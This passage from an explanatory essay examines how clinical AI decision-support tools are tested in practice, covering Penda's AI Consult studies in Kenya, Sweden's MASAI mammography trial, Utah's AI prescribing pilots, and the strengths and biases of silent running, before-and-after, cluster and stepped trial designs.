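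Penda set the boundaries between the colors by writing instructions and examples for the model, not by choosing numerical thresholds, and adjusted them when clinicians received too many red alerts. For example, early versions flagged gaps in the patient's history that Penda's clinicians had no time to fill. The colors can still be checked against outcomes like any other risk score. Physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red rating for diagnosis, 35% with yellow and 21% with green. For the choice of tests, the color did not help predict errors.

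From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda switched on AI Consult for a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. The 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. For the second group, the software only recorded the alerts it would have shown.

A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The table covers the main period, which began on March 1. Its error rates are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

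| Part of the visit | Errors without AI Consult | Errors with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7–18%) |

The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were about the same after adjustment for differences between clinicians, clinics and patients. This is good evidence that the tool improved the records, and fairly good evidence that it improved care. The evidence about care is weaker because the physicians who rated the visits never saw the patients, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end. A fuller note might have led to a better rating for the same care. The physicians also agreed only moderately about which visits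 contained errors. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The effect on patients was unclear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group (p = 0.23), but only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Unplanned return visits were about equally common in the two groups. Patients who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere, perhaps because they got the drugs they wanted, so patients' behavior was an imperfect measure of quality.

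### How the rollout changed use

During the first month, clinicians received training but little encouragement to use the tool. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the software was often too slow to be useful, so they cut the average response time to less than three seconds. Some clinicians were also filling in the record after the patient had left for the pharmacy, so the advice came too late.

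In March, Penda began a more active rollout. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others. Managers told clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved and how they compared with their peers, and praised those who did well. The share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% for those without it. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which chance could explain, and 13% afterward.

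The later figure therefore measures the software together with faster responses, coaching and feedback. A clinic that installed only the software might see a result closer to the first month's. As in the Leeds study, some of the benefit may also have come from what clinicians learned. The share of visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35% in the AI Consult group and hardly changed in the other group.

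Two patients whose cases Penda reviewed died after the tool generated red alerts that might have helped. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician was in the group without the tool and so could not see the alerts. The other was an infant with low oxygen, seen during the first month by a clinician who had the tool. The tool recommended oxygen, but red alerts did not appear reliably then, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

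### The randomized trial that followed

Four days after that study ended, a team including three of its authors from Penda began a trial at Penda's 16 clinics with patients' health as the main outcome. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which still used GPT-4o. The team enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit.

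A treatment failure meant that, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered harm or a safety lapse such as a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know the patient's group decided which events counted. Failures occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it.

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment was sensible because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients saw a clinician with the tool, and at another only 90 of 675 did. But with only 196 failures among 103 clinicians, an estimate that changes direction after adjustment is fragile. The trial neither shows a benefit nor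 rules one out. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of the failure rate, and they estimate that detecting modest changes in hospitalizations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

In a review of 2,000 visits, the records again improved with AI Consult. The odds of a higher expert rating for the diagnosis, treatment plan or notes were about 70% greater. Antibiotic prescribing for patients with fever did not clearly change, nor did the treatment of high blood pressure or childhood malnutrition. Running the model cost about four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics.

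The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Physicians in the first study found treatment errors in about half of visits, but only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most errors must therefore have caused no visible harm within two weeks, so even a large reduction in errors could prevent only a few failures. Some clinicians in the trial's control group had also probably used AI Consult in the earlier study and may have kept habits they learned there.

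Benefits can also be too rare or too slow to appear in such an average. A Penda clinician named Njeri told a reporter about a child whose problem she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery (Michigan Public, 2026). A missed diagnosis like this might not have counted as a failure in a two-week follow-up.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe to some degree. The panel thought the clinicians' decisions about the advice were justified in only 28% of cases. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool, so it is a better guide to ordinary use but a poorer one to what the tool could achieve with strong support.

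A trial in Nigeria addresses one weakness of both Penda studies, their reliance on written records. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) had health workers at two clinics write a care plan for each patient, then revise it if they wished after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinic examined and treated the same patients and judged the plans without knowing which had received feedback. Because the physicians had seen the patients themselves, a longer note was less likely to mislead them. The trial also used laboratory tests to check for common conditions.

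### Whether the results are already out of date

Models change faster than researchers can test them on patients:

| Study | Models | Data collected | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford scenarios | GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ | Late 2024 | February 2026 |
| Penda rollout | GPT-4o | January to April 2025 | July 2025 |
| Penda randomized trial | GPT-4o (May 2025 release) | April to July 2025 | June 2026 |

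Other studies have a similar delay. Huang, Xin and colleagues recruited patients for *Preliminary Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Powered Chatbot for Osteoporosis Self-Management Education* (2026) from February 2024 to March 2025 and published it in June 2026. In response to the Oxford study, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had withdrawn the model tested, and that newer models made far fewer common mistakes and were about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for a particular time rather than a fixed estimate of what such tools can do.

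The objection is strongest for the choice of action in the Oxford scenarios, where the models were wrong 44% of the time even with complete information and so had plenty of room to improve. It is weaker for diagnosis, where the models already identified 95% of the conditions and more medical knowledge could add at most five percentage points. Newer models could still reduce the failures in conversation by asking better questions, but only if users answer them and then follow the advice, which only a test with people can measure.

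ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 and which advises the public on how urgently to seek care, did badly in one offline test. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave it scenarios written by clinicians, and it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that the test's format caused some of these failures. Models were 6.4 percentage points more accurate when they could answer in a more natural exchange, and forcing them to choose between four letters led to mistakes in some cases. This suggests that a rigid format can make a model look worse, whereas the Oxford study found that complete scenarios could make one look better than it was with real users.

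Better medical knowledge would have had less effect at Penda. Experts approved of 92% of the red alerts they reviewed, yet clinicians fully followed only a fifth of them. Clinicians might trust a newer model more if it raised fewer needless alerts or suggested drugs that the clinic stocks, which some clinicians had asked for. But a newer model would not by itself make clinicians fill in the record before the patient leaves. If it were slower, its advice could also arrive after the patient has collected the wrong drug, when it is of little use. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast, and considered speed more important than the extra ability of models that reason at length before answering.

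## How field tests are designed, and how often they are done

The Penda studies could estimate the effect of AI Consult because clinicians with and without it saw patients in the same clinics during the same months. A field test needs a comparison like this because once people act on a prediction, the records no longer show what would have happened if they had ignored it.

### When a working alert looks wrong

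Suppose software flags 100 patients, 40 of whom will deteriorate without extra treatment. During silent running, when nobody sees the flags, all 40 deteriorate, so the alert's precision (the share of flagged patients who turn out to have the predicted problem) is 40%. The hospital then shows the alerts to its doctors, who treat all 100 patients and prevent 30 of the 40 from deteriorating. The recorded precision falls to 10% because the alerts led to effective treatment.

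A useless alert would also have a precision of 10% if only 10 of the 100 flagged patients were going to deteriorate and treatment saved none of them. The hospital can tell the two alerts apart by hiding the flags for a random half of the flagged patients. With the useful alert, about 40% of the patients with hidden flags would deteriorate, compared with 10% of those with visible flags, whereas with the useless alert 10% of both groups would.

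The mistake can also enter the software if the developers retrain it on the new records, because it will then estimate a 10% risk for patients like these. A hospital that treats only patients with an estimated risk of 20% or more would stop treating them, and 40 in every 100 would deteriorate again.

Offline evaluation avoids this feedback, but only by leaving out the people who would use the advice. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes a test on 257,671 stored Danish mammograms. In Denmark, as in much of Europe, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the researchers calculated what would have happened if AI had replaced the first. They had to use the second radiologist's recorded judgment, but in a clinic that radiologist might rely too heavily on the AI or look harder at a spot it had marked. The test also counted a woman as healthy if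 she remained free of cancer for 24 months, so if the AI correctly marked a slow-growing tumor that both radiologists had missed, that could count as a false alarm.

Radiologists' measured accuracy depends on the study design. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations on AI in breast imaging, AI had a higher AUC than radiologists (0.87 against 0.81) in studies where the radiologists read test sets of mammograms. The two performed about equally well in studies that used readings radiologists had made during ordinary screening.

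### Harmful models that stay accurate

A model can also keep its accuracy while it harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) gives the example of radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a medical center decides to reserve it for patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the center stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

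With some invented numbers, the effect on accuracy looks like this:

| Tumor | Patients | Alive after six months if everyone is treated | Alive after six months if only slow-growing tumors are treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing | 500 | 200 | 100 |
| Slow-growing | 500 | 300 | 300 |

The new policy causes 100 additional deaths within six months, but the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the patients it ranked lowest now do even worse. An evaluator who looked only at the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

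Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove when this can happen in a simplified setting. Doctors previously treated either everyone or nobody, and the model divides patients into two groups and leads doctors to treat only one of them. If outcomes change at all, the meaning of a change in AUC depends on the old policy and on which group now gets treatment:

| Who gets treatment with the model | Who got it before | AUC rises | AUC falls |
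|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk patients | Nobody | Harm | Benefit |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with good prospects | Nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with good prospects | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy center is in the last row. The sepsis alerts are closest to the first row, where a fall in AUC is a good sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could change how we interpret results like the low AUC of Epic's first sepsis model, although a model that does not suit the hospital's patients would also have a low AUC.

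They also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, it has not changed anybody's outcome. Either doctors still treat the same patients as before, or they have changed treatment only where it makes no difference. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 20% now survive. A calibration check would therefore reveal the problem, which is not visible in the AUC. However, the same gap could appear if the center had begun to receive sicker patients.

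Doctors usually treat some patients of each kind, so real treatment policies are less clear-cut than the ones in these proofs. But one counterexample is enough to show that good accuracy after release does not establish safety. Simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues also produced harmful cases without assuming extreme treatment effects.

### Ways to make the comparison

Silent running measures accuracy before the alerts can affect treatment, which makes it a good source for the 40% in the first example. Its typical bias comes from the care patients already receive. If doctors at one hospital notice and successfully treat half of the patients who would otherwise deteriorate, the alert will look less precise there than at a hospital where doctors notice none of them.

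Before-and-after studies, such as those of the Leeds program and COMPOSER, are cheap and include everything that happens when people use the system. Their main weakness is that other changes between the two periods can look like effects of the software. The results can also mislead if managers buy the software after an unusually bad year. Suppose a ward's death rate averages 10% but varies by chance from year to year, and its managers buy the software after a year at 12%. The next year will probably be closer to 10% whether or not the software does anything. Several years of earlier data help to correct for this.

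Randomization deals with both problems. In an individually randomized trial, staff see the software's advice for randomly chosen patients and not for the others, so the two groups differ only by chance at the start and go through the same winters, staff shortages and policy changes. The weakness is that the same doctors often treat both groups. Suppose the software cuts the share of infections that doctors miss from 20% to 10%, but doctors also learn from it and miss only 15% in patients for whom it is switched off. The trial will measure a benefit of 5 percentage points when the true benefit is 10.

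A cluster-randomized trial reduces this contamination by assigning whole groups, such as wards or all the patients of one clinician. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider it the best way to show that a prediction model is safe to use. But patients on the same ward resemble each other, so each additional one provides less new information. With m patients per ward, the number of patients needed grows by a factor of

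1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between wards. For 20 wards with 200 patients each and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is about 5. The 4,000 patients then provide about as much information as 800 randomized individually. With so few wards, chance can also give one group better staff or healthier patients. And if nurses know which wards have the software, they may enroll different kinds of patients on them.

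In a stepped introduction, every ward eventually gets the software, and chance decides the order. The SCREEN sepsis trial in Saudi Arabia worked this way. The design suits hospitals that could not install the software everywhere at once anyway, but it creates a link between the software and the calendar. Suppose deaths are falling on all wards for unrelated reasons and the alerts have no effect:

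| Quarter | Ward A | Ward B | Ward C | Death rate on every ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No alerts | No alerts | No alerts | 12% |
| 2 | Alerts | No alerts | No alerts | 11% |
| 3 | Alerts | Alerts | No alerts | 10% |
| 4 | Alerts | Alerts | Alerts | 9% |

The average death rate is 9.7% with alerts and 11.3% without them, although the alerts had no effect. Comparing wards within the same quarter correctly shows no difference. Researchers therefore have to adjust for time, and the result depends partly on how well they do it.

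Monitoring after release covers more patients over a longer period than any trial. It can detect rare harms, broken data feeds and changes in accuracy. But without a comparison group, it cannot show whether the software makes patients better off, and a fall in precision could mean that the software is failing or that it is working. Reports of harm are also incomplete, because staff can report only the problems they notice and connect with the software.

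### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the AI sent mammograms with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two, and it gave the radiologists advice as they read.

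The researchers checked early that the new method was not missing cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for the first 80,033 women: 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it (p = 0.052). Both groups had a false-positive rate of 1.5%. The difference in detection was just short of statistical significance, so the researchers presented it as evidence that detection had not declined.

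*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that, for the whole trial, detection was 29% higher with AI and radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) then reported on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. These are important because some are cancers the radiologists missed. The last two rows of the table follow from the first two.

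| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of all cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| All cancers, per 1,000 women | 8.0 | 6.8 |

Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this is a difference of about a dozen women between two groups of 53,000 and could easily be due to chance. The trial was mainly meant to show that interval cancers would not become appreciably more common when radiologists did much less reading. It did show this, which is good evidence that AI support can replace a large part of the second reading in a program like Sweden's.

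The evidence that women benefit from the extra detection is weaker. Randomization should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers, but doctors found about 1.2 more per 1,000 women in the AI group. Without AI, they would have found these cancers at a later screening or never. The extra cancers also inflate the sensitivity. If the AI group had 6.8 cancers per 1,000 women, like the other group, and still had 1.6 interval cancers per 1,000, its sensitivity would be about 77%, and the gain would be only half of that reported. Most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* takes this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. That is plausible, but a fall in advanced cancers or deaths over the following years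 would be stronger evidence.

The same paper cites a non-randomized study in which AI support was associated with 17% more detected cancers and 32% fewer false positives. MASAI confirmed the rise in detection but not the fall in false positives. The results may differ because the studies used different software and reading procedures. The non-randomized study may also have had different women or radiologists in the groups with and without AI support.

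### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is testing AI prescriptions without a comparison group. The state has allowed Nolla Health to offer an app that assesses acne in adults, using photographs of the face and the patient's answers to questions. The app then selects a treatment from a preapproved list of creams and gels. It cannot prescribe pills or treat severe acne. The pilot runs for a year, until October 5, 2027, and physicians' reviews become lighter in stages.

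ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the stages differently:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients | Two physicians approve every prescription |
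| 2 | The app prescribes for 500 patients, and a physician reviews the prescriptions daily afterward | Physicians review prescriptions weekly afterward |
| 3 | A physician reviews a sample weekly | Physicians audit at least 10% of prescriptions monthly |

According to the state, a pilot can apply to leave the first stage only if physicians have agreed with at least 95% of the AI's decisions over hundreds of cases. The app must also never have missed a "hard stop", a rule that blocks prescriptions for certain patients, such as those who are pregnant. The company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription in advance.

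In the first stage, the app is a decision support system, because a physician decides whether each patient gets the prescription. In the later stages, a physician's name is still on the prescription, but the patient can already be using the cream when a physician first looks at the case. By then, the physician can correct a mistake but not prevent it.

Staged review is worth using because it limits the harm from a bad system, but it is less useful for measuring how well a system performs. If the decision to advance depended on only the first 100 patients, an app with a true agreement rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95%, while an app with a true rate of 96% would have about a 20% chance of falling short. Reviewing "hundreds of cases" would make both errors less likely, but that is still too few for rare harms. If none of the first 600 patients had a serious reaction, the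 true risk could still be as high as 1 in 200.

Agreement may also come too easily, because a physician who sees the app's choice first may approve a treatment they would not have chosen. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations in real cases, but agreement does not show whether patients' skin improved. The pilot also cannot test the company's main argument, that AI helps people who would otherwise go without care, unless someone finds out what these patients would have done without the app. Utah could learn this by randomly offering some applicants the app and others an ordinary video appointment, then comparing their skin and costs after three months.

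The state has already improved one of its rules. In an earlier pilot, a company called Doctronic used AI to renew existing prescriptions. At first, the AI could renew all its approved drugs without prior review after 250 prescriptions in total, so 240 renewals of one kind of drug and 10 of another would have been enough for both. The state now requires 250 for each group of medications.

### What researchers usually measure

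In 2008, Kong, Xu and Yang wrote in *Clinical Decision Support Systems* that most published evaluations had focused on accuracy and few had studied the effect on care. They relied on a book from 1999 for this and did not count the studies themselves. Their recommendations are an example of what Fox and Krause had complained about. They called for better ways to represent knowledge, better inference methods, automatic learning and support for group decisions, but not for more field tests. They also cited research by Kawamoto and colleagues on what makes such systems succeed. The important features included giving advice automatically, at the time and place of the decision, and recommending an action instead of only an assessment, and a better inference method would not provide any of these.

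More recent reviews do count, and they show that many models have not even reached external validation:

| Review | Studies | External validation |
|---|---|---|
| Wahid, Kaffey and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence uncertainty quantification in radiotherapy applications* | 56 on measuring AI's uncertainty in radiotherapy | 7% used several external datasets |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning models for identifying prediabetes* | 26 on detecting or predicting raised blood sugar | 1 study |
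| Dunenova, Sarsembayev and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based assessment of tumor-infiltrating lymphocytes in breast cancer histopathology* | 51 on immune cells in breast tumors | About half |

These reviews cover narrow topics, so the percentages may not hold for medical AI in general. But skipping external validation can have serious consequences. In the one prediabetes study that included external validation, the AUC fell from 0.746 on the developers' own data to 0.590 and 0.523 in two other populations. Half of the radiotherapy studies that reported a test set had 25 or fewer patients in it. Only one of the 51 breast tumor studies reported calibration.

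Research on uncertainty methods has the same gap between theory and use that Fox and Krause described. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* (De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) reviewed 53 papers on signals such as brain waves and heartbeats, and concluded that promising methods exist but that researchers still need to study how people would use them in a clinic.

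The picture is somewhat better in cancer research. Santos and Amorim-Lopes (2025), in *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, found 56 studies that had both validated a model externally and assessed its usefulness to clinicians. They read 636 papers in full but excluded some for reasons unrelated to validation or usefulness, such as the journal's ranking, so 56 in 636 is not the share of models that pass. Their standard for usefulness was also fairly low. Comparisons between a model and clinicians on stored cases counted, and most of the studies were retrospective.

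### What the randomized trials found

Randomized trials are a small part of this literature, but there are enough to draw some conclusions. Liu and colleagues cite Garg and colleagues' 2005 review of 100 controlled trials of decision support, in which about two-thirds of the systems improved some aspect of knowledge, decisions, care or health. The improvements were mostly in what clinicians did. Only 7 of the 52 trials that measured patients' health found an improvement in it. Many of these trials were too small to detect one, so the other 45 systems may still have had an effect.

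Decision support has a modest average effect on care. Kwan and colleagues (2020), in *Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care*, combined 122 trials and found that it raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points. Results varied widely between trials, so a hospital may see a larger or smaller gain.

Trials of AI look more successful. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 trials, 81% of which reported a favorable result on their main measure. Selective publication could explain much of this. Suppose researchers test 100 useful systems and 100 useless ones, and 80 trials of the useful systems and 5 of the useless ones succeed. The true success rate is 42.5%. But if researchers publish all 85 successes and only one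 in six of the 115 failures, 82% of the published trials will be successes.

Results also depend on who runs the trial. In Garg's review, clinicians' performance improved in 74% of trials run by the system's own developers and in 28% of the others. Bias need not account for the whole gap, since developers may be better at installing their own systems and training the users. But a hospital that buys the software usually didn't develop it, so the 28% figure is probably a better guide to what it should expect.

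Liu and colleagues list reasons why systems that were good enough to reach a trial still failed to change care. Clinicians may not use the system, the advice may come too late, or it may not convince them. They may accept the advice but be unable to follow it because the drug is too expensive or the equipment is missing. They may also already be doing as well as circumstances allow. A more accurate model could help make the advice convincing but would do little about the other problems.

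### Reporting guidelines and rules after release

A trial report is more useful if it explains which of these problems occurred. DECIDE-AI, a guideline that Vasey and colleagues published in 2022, covers the stage between offline evaluation and a large trial, when a few clinicians first use a system on real patients. Researchers who follow it describe the users and their training, how the system fitted into their work, how often they agreed with its advice, and what errors and harms occurred. Such details would have been useful in Wisconsin, where nobody recorded what schools did with the dropout scores. However, DECIDE-AI is a checklist for reporting, so a study can follow every item and still have no comparison group.

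Regulators require less than a trial once a product is on sale. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their medical devices may have caused. But the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support software from regulation as a device if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. The European Union's Medical Device Regulation requires a surveillance plan for each device and reports of serious incidents, and Great Britain strengthened its surveillance rules in June 2025. The EU's AI Act adds monitoring duties for high-risk AI, but these will not apply to medical devices before August 2027.

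None of these rules routinely requires comparing patients treated with and without the software. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also examined the FDA's guiding principles for machine learning and a European Medicines Agency paper on AI. They found that monitoring in both documents focuses mostly on predictive performance, and that this would not catch a model like the one in the radiotherapy example. They suggest that regulators should in some cases also require monitoring of changes in treatment and in patients' outcomes.

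Utah's agreements waive only state rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the Nolla pilot leaves federal questions open, including whether the app is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

### Cost, ethics and local results

The size of a trial, and therefore its cost, depends heavily on what it measures. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%, researchers need about 27,000 individually randomized patients. To detect a rise in timely antibiotics from 60% to 68%, they need about 1,100. Randomizing whole wards could multiply either number several times. A hospital cannot afford the larger trial for every program it buys, and for a low-risk product such as an acne app, it would not be worth the money. But software that already runs on every patient's record can make a trial much cheaper, because it can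 assign the groups and collect much of the data itself. The Penda trial included more than 39,000 visits in under three months this way. A hospital that skips the trial may spend years paying for alerts that do not help.

Some people object on ethical grounds to withholding a promising tool from half of the patients. The objection is strong if there is already good evidence that the tool works, but the radiotherapy example shows how an accurate model can cause deaths. As long as nobody knows whether patients do better with the software, the group without it is not clearly worse off. Researchers can also look at the results early, as they did in Sweden, and stop the trial if one group is doing badly. If a hospital has already decided to buy the system, a stepped introduction means that nobody has to wait for it longer than the installation requires.

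In Utah, the ethical objection was to exposing patients to the tool. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of Doctronic's renewal pilot because the state had approved it without consulting the board and might have put patients at risk. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that such agreements are meant to test whether a company can use AI safely enough to merit temporary relief from the rules. That purpose is reasonable, but it makes the lack of a comparison group harder to defend, because patients accept a risk to produce evidence that the design can only partly provide. The board has since set up a working group that reviews proposals with the state.

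The last objection to field tests is that their results may not hold elsewhere. A result from Swedish screening may not apply where radiologists have less experience, and an alert that helps a slow emergency department may do nothing for a fast one. Offline results transfer no better, as the fall in AUC from 0.746 to 0.523 shows. A hospital that wants to rely on someone else's trial can use silent running to find out whether the software is accurate on its own patients, then check whether its staff have the time, drugs and equipment to act on the advice. If accuracy or resources differ much from those at the trial's hospitals, it can introduce the software ward by ward in random order and measure the effect itself.
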